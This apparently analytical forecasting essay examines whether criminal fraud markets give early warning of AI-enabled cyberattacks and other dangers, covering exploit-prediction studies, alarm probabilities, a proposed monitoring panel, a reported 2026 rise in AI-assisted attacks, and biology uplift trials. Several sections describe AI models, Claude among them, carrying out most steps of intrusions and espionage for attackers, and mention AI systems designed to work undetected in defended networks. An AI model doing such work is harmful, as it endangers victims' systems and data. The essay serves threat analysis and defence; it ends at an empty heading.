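The name "Granger causality" is misleading, because the test is about prediction. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm without causing it. Adverts can Granger-cause intrusions even if new model releases drive both, as long as fraudsters adopt each model before intruders do. That may not matter to someone who only wants a warning. But in that case closing the fraud forums wouldn't prevent any intrusions, and if the first forecast included release dates, adding adverts might not improve it. The test also assumes that the relationship stays the same throughout, and quarterly data can't reveal a lead of three weeks.

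Only about 16 quarters have passed since ChatGPT's release. A Granger test that uses two past quarters of each series must estimate five numbers from 14 usable quarters. Even for a simple correlation between quarterly changes, an analyst would need about 85 quarters, or 21 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.6 would need about 20 quarters.

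Monthly figures would give 48 observations instead of 16, but six monthly observations of the same fraud surge still amount to one event. Some outcomes have no usable history, because the FBI has published AI-related losses for only one year.

### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

The closest precedents are studies of software flaws. Each publicly disclosed flaw gets an identification number, which forum members often quote. Researchers can therefore match posts to flaws and check whether attackers later exploited the flaws.

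*Proactive Identification of Cybersecurity Threats Using Online Sources* (Almukaynizi, 2019) covers 12,598 flaws disclosed in 2015 and 2016. The security company Symantec had detected attacks using 306 of them, or 2.4%. Members of more than 120 hacking sites, on the dark web or otherwise hidden from search engines, had mentioned 378 flaws. Attackers exploited 52 of those, or 13.8%, which is nearly six times the overall rate. But many of the mentions came too late to warn of an attack. Just over 60% of the first mentions of exploited flaws fell within 100 days before or after the first detected attack, and the rest came more than 100 days after it.

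Almukaynizi then trained a model on the earliest 70% of the flaws and tested it on the rest. The model used forum posts, official descriptions and any published code demonstrating an attack. Of the flaws it flagged, 45% were exploited (precision), and it flagged 35% of all exploited flaws (recall). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40. Using the standard severity score alone gave an F1 score of at most 0.15.

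Dark-web posts can explain little of this improvement, because the test set contained only four cases from the dark web. To get more, Almukaynizi stopped splitting the data by time, which gave 32 exploited flaws. The model caught 12 of them with or without the dark-web information, but adding that information raised precision from 23% to 67%, reducing the number of alarms from about 52 to about 18. Because the model could now learn from later flaws to "predict" earlier ones, this result doesn't show that the information would be as useful in real forecasting.

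*Patch Before Exploited*, the published version, reports that the model can catch 90% of exploited flaws while wrongly flagging 13% of the others, and describes it as highly effective on that basis. Only 1.2% of the flaws in this test were exploited. Among 10,000 flaws, the model would correctly flag 108 and wrongly flag about 1,284, so only about one alarm in 13 would be right.

Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017) show in *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* how much such scores depend on how the test is designed. They predicted, for each of 38,129 flaws, whether anyone would publish code demonstrating an attack, then made the test more realistic in stages.

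| Test conditions | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of exploited and unexploited flaws | 0.84 |
| Realistic proportion, with 17% exploited | 0.69 |
| Training on earlier flaws, testing on later ones | 0.39 |
| Also leaving out flaws with attack code before disclosure | 0.05 |

The last drop is so large because most of the attack code already existed when the flaws became public. A database search would have found 59% of the exploited flaws without any forecasting. Leaving these flaws out also makes the remaining exploited ones rarer and harder to find, but that explains only part of the drop. When the researchers removed the same proportion at random, the score was still 0.17. Replacing the official descriptions with Twitter posts brought no improvement.

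Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities*, come closest to testing whether online talk leads or lags exploitation. For 24 flaws, they compared daily reports of exploitation with general mentions and with the publication of attack code, at every lag from 14 days behind to 14 days ahead. The correlations were highest on the same day, at 0.32 for mentions and 0.29 for code, and fell about equally in both directions, so online activity was a coincident indicator rather than a leading one.

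The dates may partly explain this, because many of the exploitation reports come from a US government catalogue that adds flaws in batches. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the catalogue records when officials listed a flaw, not when attacks began. If officials take ten days to list a flaw, a post that appears ten days after the first attack will seem to have appeared the same day, so the true lead could be negative.

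### Why software flaws are easier to forecast than capability shifts

Later systems do much better. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a public model that gives each known flaw a probability of exploitation. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compares an early version with the simple rule of repairing every flaw that scores at least 8 out of 10 for severity. The rule covered 49% of the exploited flaws, but attackers had exploited only 8% of the flaws it selected.

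According to *SecScore* (2024), the F1 score of EPSS rose from 0.30 in the first version to 0.45 in the second and 0.73 in the third. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the 2021 model predicted exploitation within 12 months of disclosure, while later versions predict it within the next 30 days (*Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness*, 2026). Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* says the fifth version, due for release in June 2026, is 23% better than its predecessor.

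Much of the progress came from more data. The first version of EPSS used 16 variables and the third used 1,477. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes training the third version on 6.4 million observed attempts to exploit flaws. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* that by the fourth version, the developers had evidence of attackers exploiting about 12,000 flaws every month. The developers can make thousands of forecasts today and score them all within 30 days.

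A forecaster of dangerous AI capabilities might see one or two events in a year. No register numbers and dates these events, and experts may disagree about whether a given one happened. If AI-run intrusions spread in 2026 and another capability spreads in 2029, the forecaster will have two cases with different causes.

Similar past cases also help forecast a new case that has little history. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy forecast the daily number of reports about a security flaw, and found that 10 days of its history combined with records of other flaws gave better forecasts than 30 days of its history alone. Nobody has a comparable collection of past shifts in AI capability.

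The short history is also a reason to use simple methods. In another of their tests, a seven-day average had the smallest error, and a model that extended the recent trend had an error about 17 times as large. An analyst who sees AI adverts double in a quarter should be wary of assuming they will double again.

### How Google Flu Trends failed

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of an online signal that worked at first and then failed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the spread of flu in the United States from search queries. Official figures, based on visits to doctors, took about two weeks to appear, so a reliable earlier estimate would have been valuable.

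Google's researchers compared 50 million common search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the 45 terms that worked best together. With so many terms to choose from, some were bound to match by accident. The researchers had to exclude searches about high-school basketball, for example, because they also rise in winter.

The system missed the first wave of swine flu in the spring of 2009, and Google revised it. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised system estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed. Heavy news coverage of flu that winter probably led many healthy people to search for symptoms. Google had also been changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, so the same amount of illness could produce more flu searches than before. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

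David Lazer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2014 that a projection from the old official figures had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two roughly halved Google's error, so the searches did contain useful information. Measuring how much required comparing them with the simpler predictor.

Criminal forums share both weaknesses, since press stories and forum-run chatbots generate posts there too. Forecasts based on fraud data are also harder to check. Google could compare its estimates with official figures every week, while an analyst trying to predict AI-assisted intrusions may wait a year for a count.

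### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that AI-assisted intrusions will double in the next six months. The share of adverts that claim to use AI then passes a threshold she set beforehand. In the past, this alarm has gone off before 60% of such rises, but also in 30% of the periods that no rise followed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Out of 100 similar periods, 20 would lead to a rise, with an alarm in 12 of them. The other 80 would produce 24 false alarms. The chance of a rise after an alarm is therefore:

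12 ÷ (12 + 24) = 33%

If the false-alarm rate were 10%, there would be only eight false alarms, and the chance of a rise after an alarm would be 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. At a 30% false-alarm rate, even a signal that caught all 20 rises would give only 20 ÷ 44, or 45%, so reducing false alarms can matter more than catching every rise. If the signal catches 12 of the 20 rises and the false-alarm rate is 30%, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a rise from 20% to 12.5%.

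The analyst also has to estimate the 60% hit rate from past cases. If the alarm went off before three of five earlier rises, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. With 30% false alarms, the probability of a rise after an alarm would then range from 11% to 44%. At the low end, an alarm should lower the analyst's estimate of the chance of a rise.

Several alarms can create false confidence if they aren't independent. An alarm with a 60% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate is twice as likely before a rise as at other times, so it doubles the odds of a rise, for example from 1:4 to 1:2. Three independent alarms like this would raise the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67%. But if the three alarms are a count of AI adverts, a count of forum threads about AI and a security company's report based on the same forums, one exciting model release could set off all three.

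The second alarm should count only for what it adds to the first. Suppose that once the advert alarm has gone off, the thread-count alarm also goes off 90% of the time before a rise and 80% of the time otherwise. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 33% to 36%. If the third measure only repeats the first two, it should not change the probability.

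### A small monitoring panel

A few measures from different kinds of sources are more useful than 20 from the same forums. The panel below has five. Its thresholds are untested starting points.

| Measure | What would count as an alarm | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new adverts on five named forums that claim to use AI | Doubles in six months | Whether buyers receive a working product |
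| Price of services that bypass image safeguards | Halves while sales hold steady | Whether sellers changed what they offer |
| Share of AI threads about maintaining or selling finished projects | Doubles in six months | Whether the collection of forums changed |
| Confirmed deepfakes per 100,000 identity checks | Doubles in six months | Whether the company changed its software |
| Share of investigated intrusions in which AI did technical work | Doubles in a year, with at least 20 cases | Whether investigators changed their definition |

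The first measure comes from Dupont, who suggests in Help Net Security that certain thresholds could show when criminal AI is moving from an experimental phase to an industrial one. He doesn't say what the thresholds should be. An analyst has to choose one before seeing the data and then keep it long enough to count the false alarms.

Hughes and colleagues suggest the price measure as a proxy for how well some safeguards work. In 2023, a seller of fake nude images charged $1 for one picture and $75 for 90. People pay for such a service partly because mainstream image generators refuse to make these pictures, so a falling price could mean that safeguards are getting weaker. One test is early 2026, when the image generator Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people for ordinary users. If prices didn't fall then, the measure probably doesn't work.

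Software could do some of the sorting, since reading every AI thread would be slow. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) presents a program that sorts CrimeBB threads about software flaws by whether they discuss demonstration code, turning that code into a weapon, or actual attacks. Researchers could train a similar program to separate curiosity about an AI tool from complaints about running it, and check a random sample of its results by hand.

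The adverts, prices and threads come largely from the same people, so the analyst should treat them as one source of evidence. Identity checks are a second source and investigations a third, although a new model could affect all three. Confirmed intrusions are close to the outcome, so they may reveal a rise only after it has started. Each quarter, she should publish the panel's forecast next to one based on release dates and benchmark scores, so readers can see what the panel adds.

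### What would trigger a revision

After a run of false alarms, the analyst should raise her estimate of the false-alarm rate. If quarters are independent, the chance of two or more false alarms in four quiet quarters is about 5% when the rate is 10%, and 35% when it is 30%. Two false alarms in a year would be good evidence against the lower rate, and she should then stop turning alarms into a 60% forecast. If the panel's average Brier score is worse than the simple forecast's after eight quarters, she should give the panel no weight until it improves.

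When the outcome becomes more or less common, the forecast needs a new starting probability, even if the signal works as before. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a recent example. If AI tools find thousands of flaws that nobody attacks, the average flaw becomes less likely to be attacked, and a model trained on older flaws will raise too many alarms. The relationship between the signal and the outcome can change too. Dumitraș (2015) and his colleagues could not reproduce the performance of a model built on flaws from 1991 to 2007, and he attributes the failure to changes since then.

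If a forum closes or a company replaces its detection software, the analyst should start a new series and run it alongside the old one for as long as she can. She should also recheck the panel if sellers learn about it, because they can post fake adverts for almost nothing. Almukaynizi tested a similar attack by adding invented dark-web discussions to the data. Random discussions did little damage to the model, but copies of official descriptions did more, especially when its training data contained none.

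A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Bullough and colleagues note that attackers may move to less defended targets once a prediction becomes widely known. If an alarm leads AI companies to tighten their safeguards and the expected rise never comes, the panel's Brier score will worsen. The analyst should therefore record who acted on each alarm and when, and score those quarters separately.

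## Checking the signal against the cyberattacks of 2026

British officials date a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks to September 2026. Forecasters can use this rise to check whether criminal markets showed early signs of something more serious than fraud. One case can't show how often a signal works, and nobody had set an alarm threshold beforehand. But dated records of criminal activity run up to July, so we can compare what an observer knew then with what followed.

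### What an observer knew by July

Hughes and colleagues' forum data end on 10 July. By then, the forums showed mass use of Claude for ordinary coding and a busy trade in resold AI accounts, some of them fake. Members had also begun to discuss AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions, but mostly for routine administrative work and running bots. They talked much more than before about phone farms, banks of mobile phones that help automated accounts get past platforms' checks.

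None of this suggested that a wave of break-ins was coming. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026, and their main advice to companies, governments and police was "don't panic".

Other evidence was more worrying. Closed models released in April were much better at hacking, and open-weight models were only months behind. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. Martin quotes its estimate of the timing: "not years, it is months". In an analysis published the same month, Anthropic reported that riskier attackers made up a growing share of the accounts it had banned.

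The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that in the spring Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was handling nationally significant incidents at about the same rate as the previous October. An observer in July could therefore have made a reassuring or an alarming forecast, depending on which source she trusted.

### What happened from September

The rise in attacks took a while to become visible. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials were still saying much the same. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dated the rise to September.

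The NCSC's annual review, which includes *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), could not have shown the rise because it covers the year that ended on 31 August. But officials said nothing about the rise until late November, which suggests that it was small at first or that they recognised it only after investigating. The public learned of it up to 12 weeks after it began.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the increase in AI-assisted hacks affected several sectors. According to Martin, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The AI systems were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. They were also "noisy", or easy for defenders to detect.

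Figures from Japan show a much sharper change. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October would bring about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. However, the count covers all such breaches, and AI's part in many of them is only suspected. One attack can also produce many reports if it hits a supplier that holds data for hundreds of companies.

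*Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) found that some firms were struggling with the number of attacks and blamed AI, though others disagreed. The FBI said on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

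| Source | What rose or appeared | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | AI-assisted attacks since September, with no count | The agency identified the software |
| FBI | Campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October | The agency describes them as AI-enabled |
| Nippon.com | Breach reports in Japan, more than eightfold | Suspected in many cases |
| Kobie | Demand for security companies' help | Some companies blame AI, others disagree |

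Together, these sources are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn. They don't show how large the increase was, because the source with the clearest evidence of AI use gives no figure, and the best figure comes from a source in which AI use is only suspected.

### Did the forums give a warning?

The simplest reading is that the signal failed. Researchers who had read thousands of forum threads advised against panic, and attacks rose within two months of the end of their data. The advice described what had happened so far and wasn't a forecast for the autumn. Hughes and colleagues said that a major innovation might later spread beyond its niche. But anyone relying on the forums for early warning would have found the lack of disruption reassuring.

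We can put a price on that reassurance by scoring the invented probabilities from the earlier alarm example, given that a rise then happened.

| Forecast in July | Probability of a rise | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the forums | 20% | 0.64 |
| Forums give no alarm | 12.5% | 0.77 |
| Forums give an alarm | 33% | 0.44 |

The forums would have made the forecast better or worse depending on the measure used, so anyone choosing a measure now can make them look right or wrong. Offers of AI tools for breaking into networks gave no obvious alarm, so relying on them would have made the forecast worse. But complaints about technical debt, a better sign of real use, had become much more common since January and might well have crossed a threshold for an alarm, which would have improved the forecast.

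On a more favourable reading, the signal partly worked. Forum members had been automating routine work and trading the resold access that, according to the NCSC, helped make the attacks cheap. They had also been using AI to work faster without inventing new crimes, which resembles the NCSC's description of the attacks as faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones.

I find this reading too generous. Forum members had been reselling access to AI since 2023, so the trade can't explain why attacks rose in September 2026 and not a year earlier. Lawful programmers were adopting the same coding tools at the same time, and the attack software came from professional security testers. The forums were evidence that criminals could get capable models, but a warning also required evidence that they were about to use them for break-ins.

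The Five Eyes alert was a better warning than the forums. It gave a timescale of months, and a reported rise in attacks followed about three months later. Its wording was vague enough to fit many outcomes, but a forecaster who relied on the alert and on model release dates would have been more worried in July than one who relied on the forums.

### What AI companies saw

AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do, even if the attackers never post on a forum. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and caution, 35 for how far the model could help, and 30 for actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose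 from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

Most attackers still used AI mainly to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. But requests were shifting towards work on networks that attackers had already entered, while activity classed as phishing fell by 8.6%. This is consistent with attackers learning to use AI for deception first and for intrusion later, but they may equally have moved their phishing to another company's model, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

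The analysis came out on 3 June, about three months before the rise began, which makes it the best warning I know of from data on attackers' own behaviour. But the jump from 33.5% to 56.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

A rising share also doesn't show that the number of riskier attackers grew. Suppose 521 of the 832 accounts came from the first half of the year and 311 from the second, with about 175 riskier ones in each. The share would rise almost exactly as Anthropic reported:

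175 ÷ 521 ≈ 34%, and 175 ÷ 311 ≈ 56%

In this example, the number of riskier accounts stays the same, and the change occurs only because low-risk accounts disappear. Publishing the monthly number of accounts, with the same selection rules throughout, would remove this doubt.

Anthropic's data and the forums also give different impressions of how much skill attackers need. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), and that people with low or medium skill were increasingly using AI in live operations. On the forums, beginners complained that they got nothing useful from it. These accounts can both be true, because a beginner who gives up after an hour is likely to complain on a forum but unlikely to leave enough evidence for a detailed file at Anthropic. The company's sample therefore leans towards people who had some success.

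A more serious weakness is that Anthropic's figures will improve if attackers switch from Claude to an open-weight model, while the danger stays the same or grows. This is a real possibility, since the NCSC says such models helped lower the cost of the autumn attacks.

### Whether states came first

One attacker in Anthropic's data, the group behind the espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state, received the maximum score of 100. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. People set the strategy and appear to have kept control of the most important decisions, including the final extraction of data. Claude did most of the work in between and chose many of its next steps without waiting for an operator.

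The group used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk attackers did. It stood out because it had connected a model to existing software so that the model could run one stage after another. Anyone who only counted techniques would have missed the most important case in the data.

Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite a rebuttal suggesting that the AI often failed, and note that AI companies generally don't publish the data behind such reports. Frequent failures would matter less if attempts were cheap, as they were in the autumn of 2026. The campaign also used the same general combination of an AI model and security-testing software, and it became public ten months before the rise.

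This doesn't prove that states were ahead of criminals. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 had already described a criminal who used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. Public evidence can't show who was first, because intelligence services try to keep their methods secret. The Record mentions leaked Chinese documents about building AI systems that could work undetected inside defended networks, and such systems would never appear on a forum.

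Both attackers used a mainstream product, which matters more for the claim that criminal markets lead. They didn't have to wait for someone to package and sell AI-run intrusion, and even months later researchers found no established forum trade in it. The criminal market therefore lagged behind the attacks, though individual criminals may well have adopted the capability early.

State activity also makes it harder to match cyberattacks to the signal from fraud markets. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* attributes three-quarters of cyberattacks on that infrastructure to foreign governments. The FBI says that both criminals and state-backed groups use the autumn's most prominent attack software. A count of AI-assisted attacks on British infrastructure could double because of decisions in Moscow or Beijing, without any change in what criminals buy. A test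 of fraud markets should count criminal intrusions separately, even though investigators often can't tell who was responsible.

### How the UK's official forecast did

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027 drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, and academic and public sources, so forum evidence may have contributed. Most of its judgements use the British government's probability scale, where "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%.

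| Judgement in May 2025 | Stated likelihood | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | A marked rise, with no published count |
| AI improves existing methods rather than creating new kinds of threat | Highly likely | Attackers exploited familiar weaknesses |
| AI tools reach a wider range of states and other attackers | Highly likely | Criminals and state-backed groups used the same software |
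| Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | Disclosed cases came close, but people still directed the best-documented one |

The NCSC assessment correctly predicted the general pattern of 2026 more than a year ahead. The NCSC also expected that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI, while most other groups would repurpose commercial and open models. That fits the espionage campaign and the autumn attacks reasonably well. It also expected skilled criminals to adapt AI-enabled security-testing products and rent them to others. The adaptation has happened, but there is much less evidence of criminals renting the products out.

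The assessment was much less useful for timing. "To 2027" covers more than a year and a half, and a small increase in attacks at any point would have made the first judgement correct. A company deciding whether to hire security staff for the autumn would have learned little from it.

An earlier forecast has the same problem. In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. That period ended eight months before the marked rise. If the forecast meant a rise that outsiders could see, it was probably too early. If it meant only that there would be more attacks than there would have been without AI, nobody can check it.

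The NCSC more recently forecast AI-enabled attacks on old technology "at scale" by 2028. That date may be too late, because the autumn attacks may already have been the start of this. In December 2026, the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The title is consistent with the agency's November finding that attackers had no new capabilities, since the best models can improve well before most attackers use them. But it suggests that a forecast based only on the autumn's attackers would soon be out of date.

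### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful test would extend the forum data from July to December. In November the NCSC named six pieces of attack software, and most of those names are far easier to search for than "model" or "prompt". Researchers could find when forum members first mentioned each one, first offered it as a service and first complained about running it. If offers and practical questions multiplied in July or August, those posts were a warning that nobody was tracking. If the discussion began in late November, it was probably a reaction to the news.

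Investigators could also publish how attackers got access to a model. Suppose they traced 100 criminal intrusions and found that 60 used accounts bought from resellers on the forums. The account trade would then be an important source of access for attackers, and its volume and prices would be worth including in future forecasts. If 90 of the intrusions had instead used a downloaded open-weight model, the release dates of such models would be the better signal.

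The total number of attacks matters as well. If criminals carried out 100 attacks a month in both spring and autumn, but used AI in 10 of them in spring and 60 in autumn, AI-assisted attacks would have risen sixfold while the total stayed the same. Japan's figures suggest a real increase there, unless they come from a few large breaches. In Britain, monthly figures starting in the spring would show whether AI added attacks or mostly replaced older ways of carrying them out. Investigators should also record how they recognised the AI, because current tools are easy to detect, and a shift to less detectable ones could make the count fall while attacks continue to rise.

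## From fraud to other dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used AI to break into companies while also running an online shop for stolen payment cards. Someone like this runs fraud and intrusion as one business and will soon try a tool that helps with one on the other. Someone who wanted a biological weapon would have a different aim, need different skills and have no reason to use a market for stolen cards. Whether fraud gives warning of another danger therefore depends on how far the two involve the same aims, skills and markets.

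### Six conditions for carrying the inference over

Fraudsters find out quickly whether a new tool works because each failed attempt costs them little. Suppose an AI phone call costs 50 cents, and one call in 1,000 brings in $2,000. The average call brings in $2, four times its cost, even though 99.9% of calls fail. Someone making 5,000 calls a week will soon know whether they are profitable. If thousands of other people are also testing the tool, some of them will find a use that works and others will copy it.

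How fast fraudsters discover a newly usable AI ability depends on four conditions: many people want the result, they learn quickly whether an attempt succeeded, failure does them little harm, and each attempt is cheap. If another dangerous use of AI meets these conditions, the people pursuing it will probably discover a newly usable ability about as fast as fraudsters. If it doesn't, the ability may go unused for years, or only a few well-funded groups may use it.

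The fifth condition is that the danger depends on the same ability as the fraud. Lawfare points out that in matching OpenAI's o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced general reasoning skills, which posed little specific risk. AI companies mostly fear narrower abilities, such as helping people cause harm with biological weapons. Fraudsters buy general abilities like fluent speech, realistic faces and software that can carry out long tasks unattended, so their purchases reveal little about the narrow ones.

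The last condition is that the danger doesn't require scarce materials or hands-on skill. As an invented example, suppose a harmful project has three stages (planning, getting materials and practical work) and a beginner has a 10% chance of managing each. The chance of managing all three is 0.1%. If AI raises the chance for planning to 90%, the total rises to 0.9%, which is nine times as high, but the beginner still fails about 99 times out of 100. If AI also raises the chance for practical work to 50%, the total is 4.5%. A large improvement in one stage can therefore leave the danger small while the other stages are still difficult.

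Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to spend. A large scam centre has plenty of money and organisation but probably nobody who knows any biology, while a lone scientist may have the knowledge and little else. How much a model helps one of them is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help the other.

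### Four dangers compared

The entries in this table are judgements, and several could change as models improve.

| Condition | Persuasion and impersonation | Software intrusion | Abusive imagery | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability as fraud | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only for some planning |
| Many motivated users | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quick feedback | Impersonation only | Usually | Yes | No |
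| Failure does little harm to the user | Yes | Often | Yes | No |
| Cheap attempts | Yes | Increasingly | Yes | No |
| No scarce materials or hands-on skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Impersonation is the easiest case because so much fraud is impersonation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI-written text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. If scammers keep paying for cloned voices, someone who wants to impersonate a government minister can buy the same product.

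Changing people's political beliefs is less like fraud. In experiments, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, but there is little evidence of how well they persuade people outside the laboratory. Propagandists may never find out whether they changed a voter's mind, whereas scammers know within days whether a victim has paid. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes up to 2025, and likely contributed to influence operations. The adoption of AI for fraud is therefore good evidence about its use for fake identities, but much weaker evidence about its use for propaganda.

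Software intrusion meets most of the conditions. Anthropic describes one breach that went from first access to bulk theft in only hours, and another operation in which AI agents gathered login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. An attacker who fails at one company can usually try the next. But a romance-scam chatbot never has to find a flaw in software, so its success is weak evidence about hacking. Even within hacking, success at easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a school-level hacking contest in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one.

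Fraudsters' use of agents would be more informative than their use of chatbots. In 2025, AI systems attempting long attacks tended to lose track of what they had done and fail to recover from simple errors. An agent that could run a scam for three weeks without help would have overcome much the same problems.

Even so, fraudsters may not be the first to use such agents. By September 2026, Anthropic had found "every class of actors" it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using the method behind the largely automated espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so most criminals may still work differently. Here, though, criminals seem to have followed a state-linked group. The six conditions help in judging whether a capability can spread between fraud and another dangerous use, but not in which of them it will appear first.

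Sexual imagery made without consent meets all six conditions, yet fraud gives little warning of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates, mostly girls. These pupils can see immediately whether a picture is convincing, and many of the tools cost nothing. They don't need a criminal market, so the abuse can spread without any change in fraud.

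Forum data can also miss this abuse. Dupont and colleagues, for example, left AI pornography out of their sample. Repeated surveys would measure it better, but most of the evidence so far comes from collections of individual incidents, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent rise is new abuse and how much is better reporting.

### Evidence on biological misuse

Biological weapons meet almost none of the conditions. Few people want them, an attempt can take a long time, and a failure may injure or expose the person trying. The work also needs materials and practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

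*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of relevant biology tasks without human guidance. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result surprised many experts, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial.

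So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded, and about 13 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, so AI could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

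AI helps much more with work done on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. This figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested 57 participants on questions, coding and other digital tasks. In a larger trial, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 teams played attackers seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI's help stayed below the threshold for concern overall, and biology was the area of least concern.

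But the physical barrier may be lower than the mid-2025 trial suggests. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the AI had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill were therefore caused by the AI's advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. We won't know how much of the barrier is left until somebody repeats the trial with current models.

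Forecasters expect the risk of an outbreak to grow more slowly than the help AI gives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One would expect this if AI removed one obstacle but left others.

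Fraud data can't fill the gaps in this evidence, because running a scam doesn't show whether a beginner can do laboratory work. The people in the few disclosed cases were also very different from fraudsters. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says the five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* adds that vaccine research can look much like weapons work, and that the company erred on the side of caution. Some of the five cases may therefore have involved legitimate research.

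### Why the absence of a signal is weak evidence

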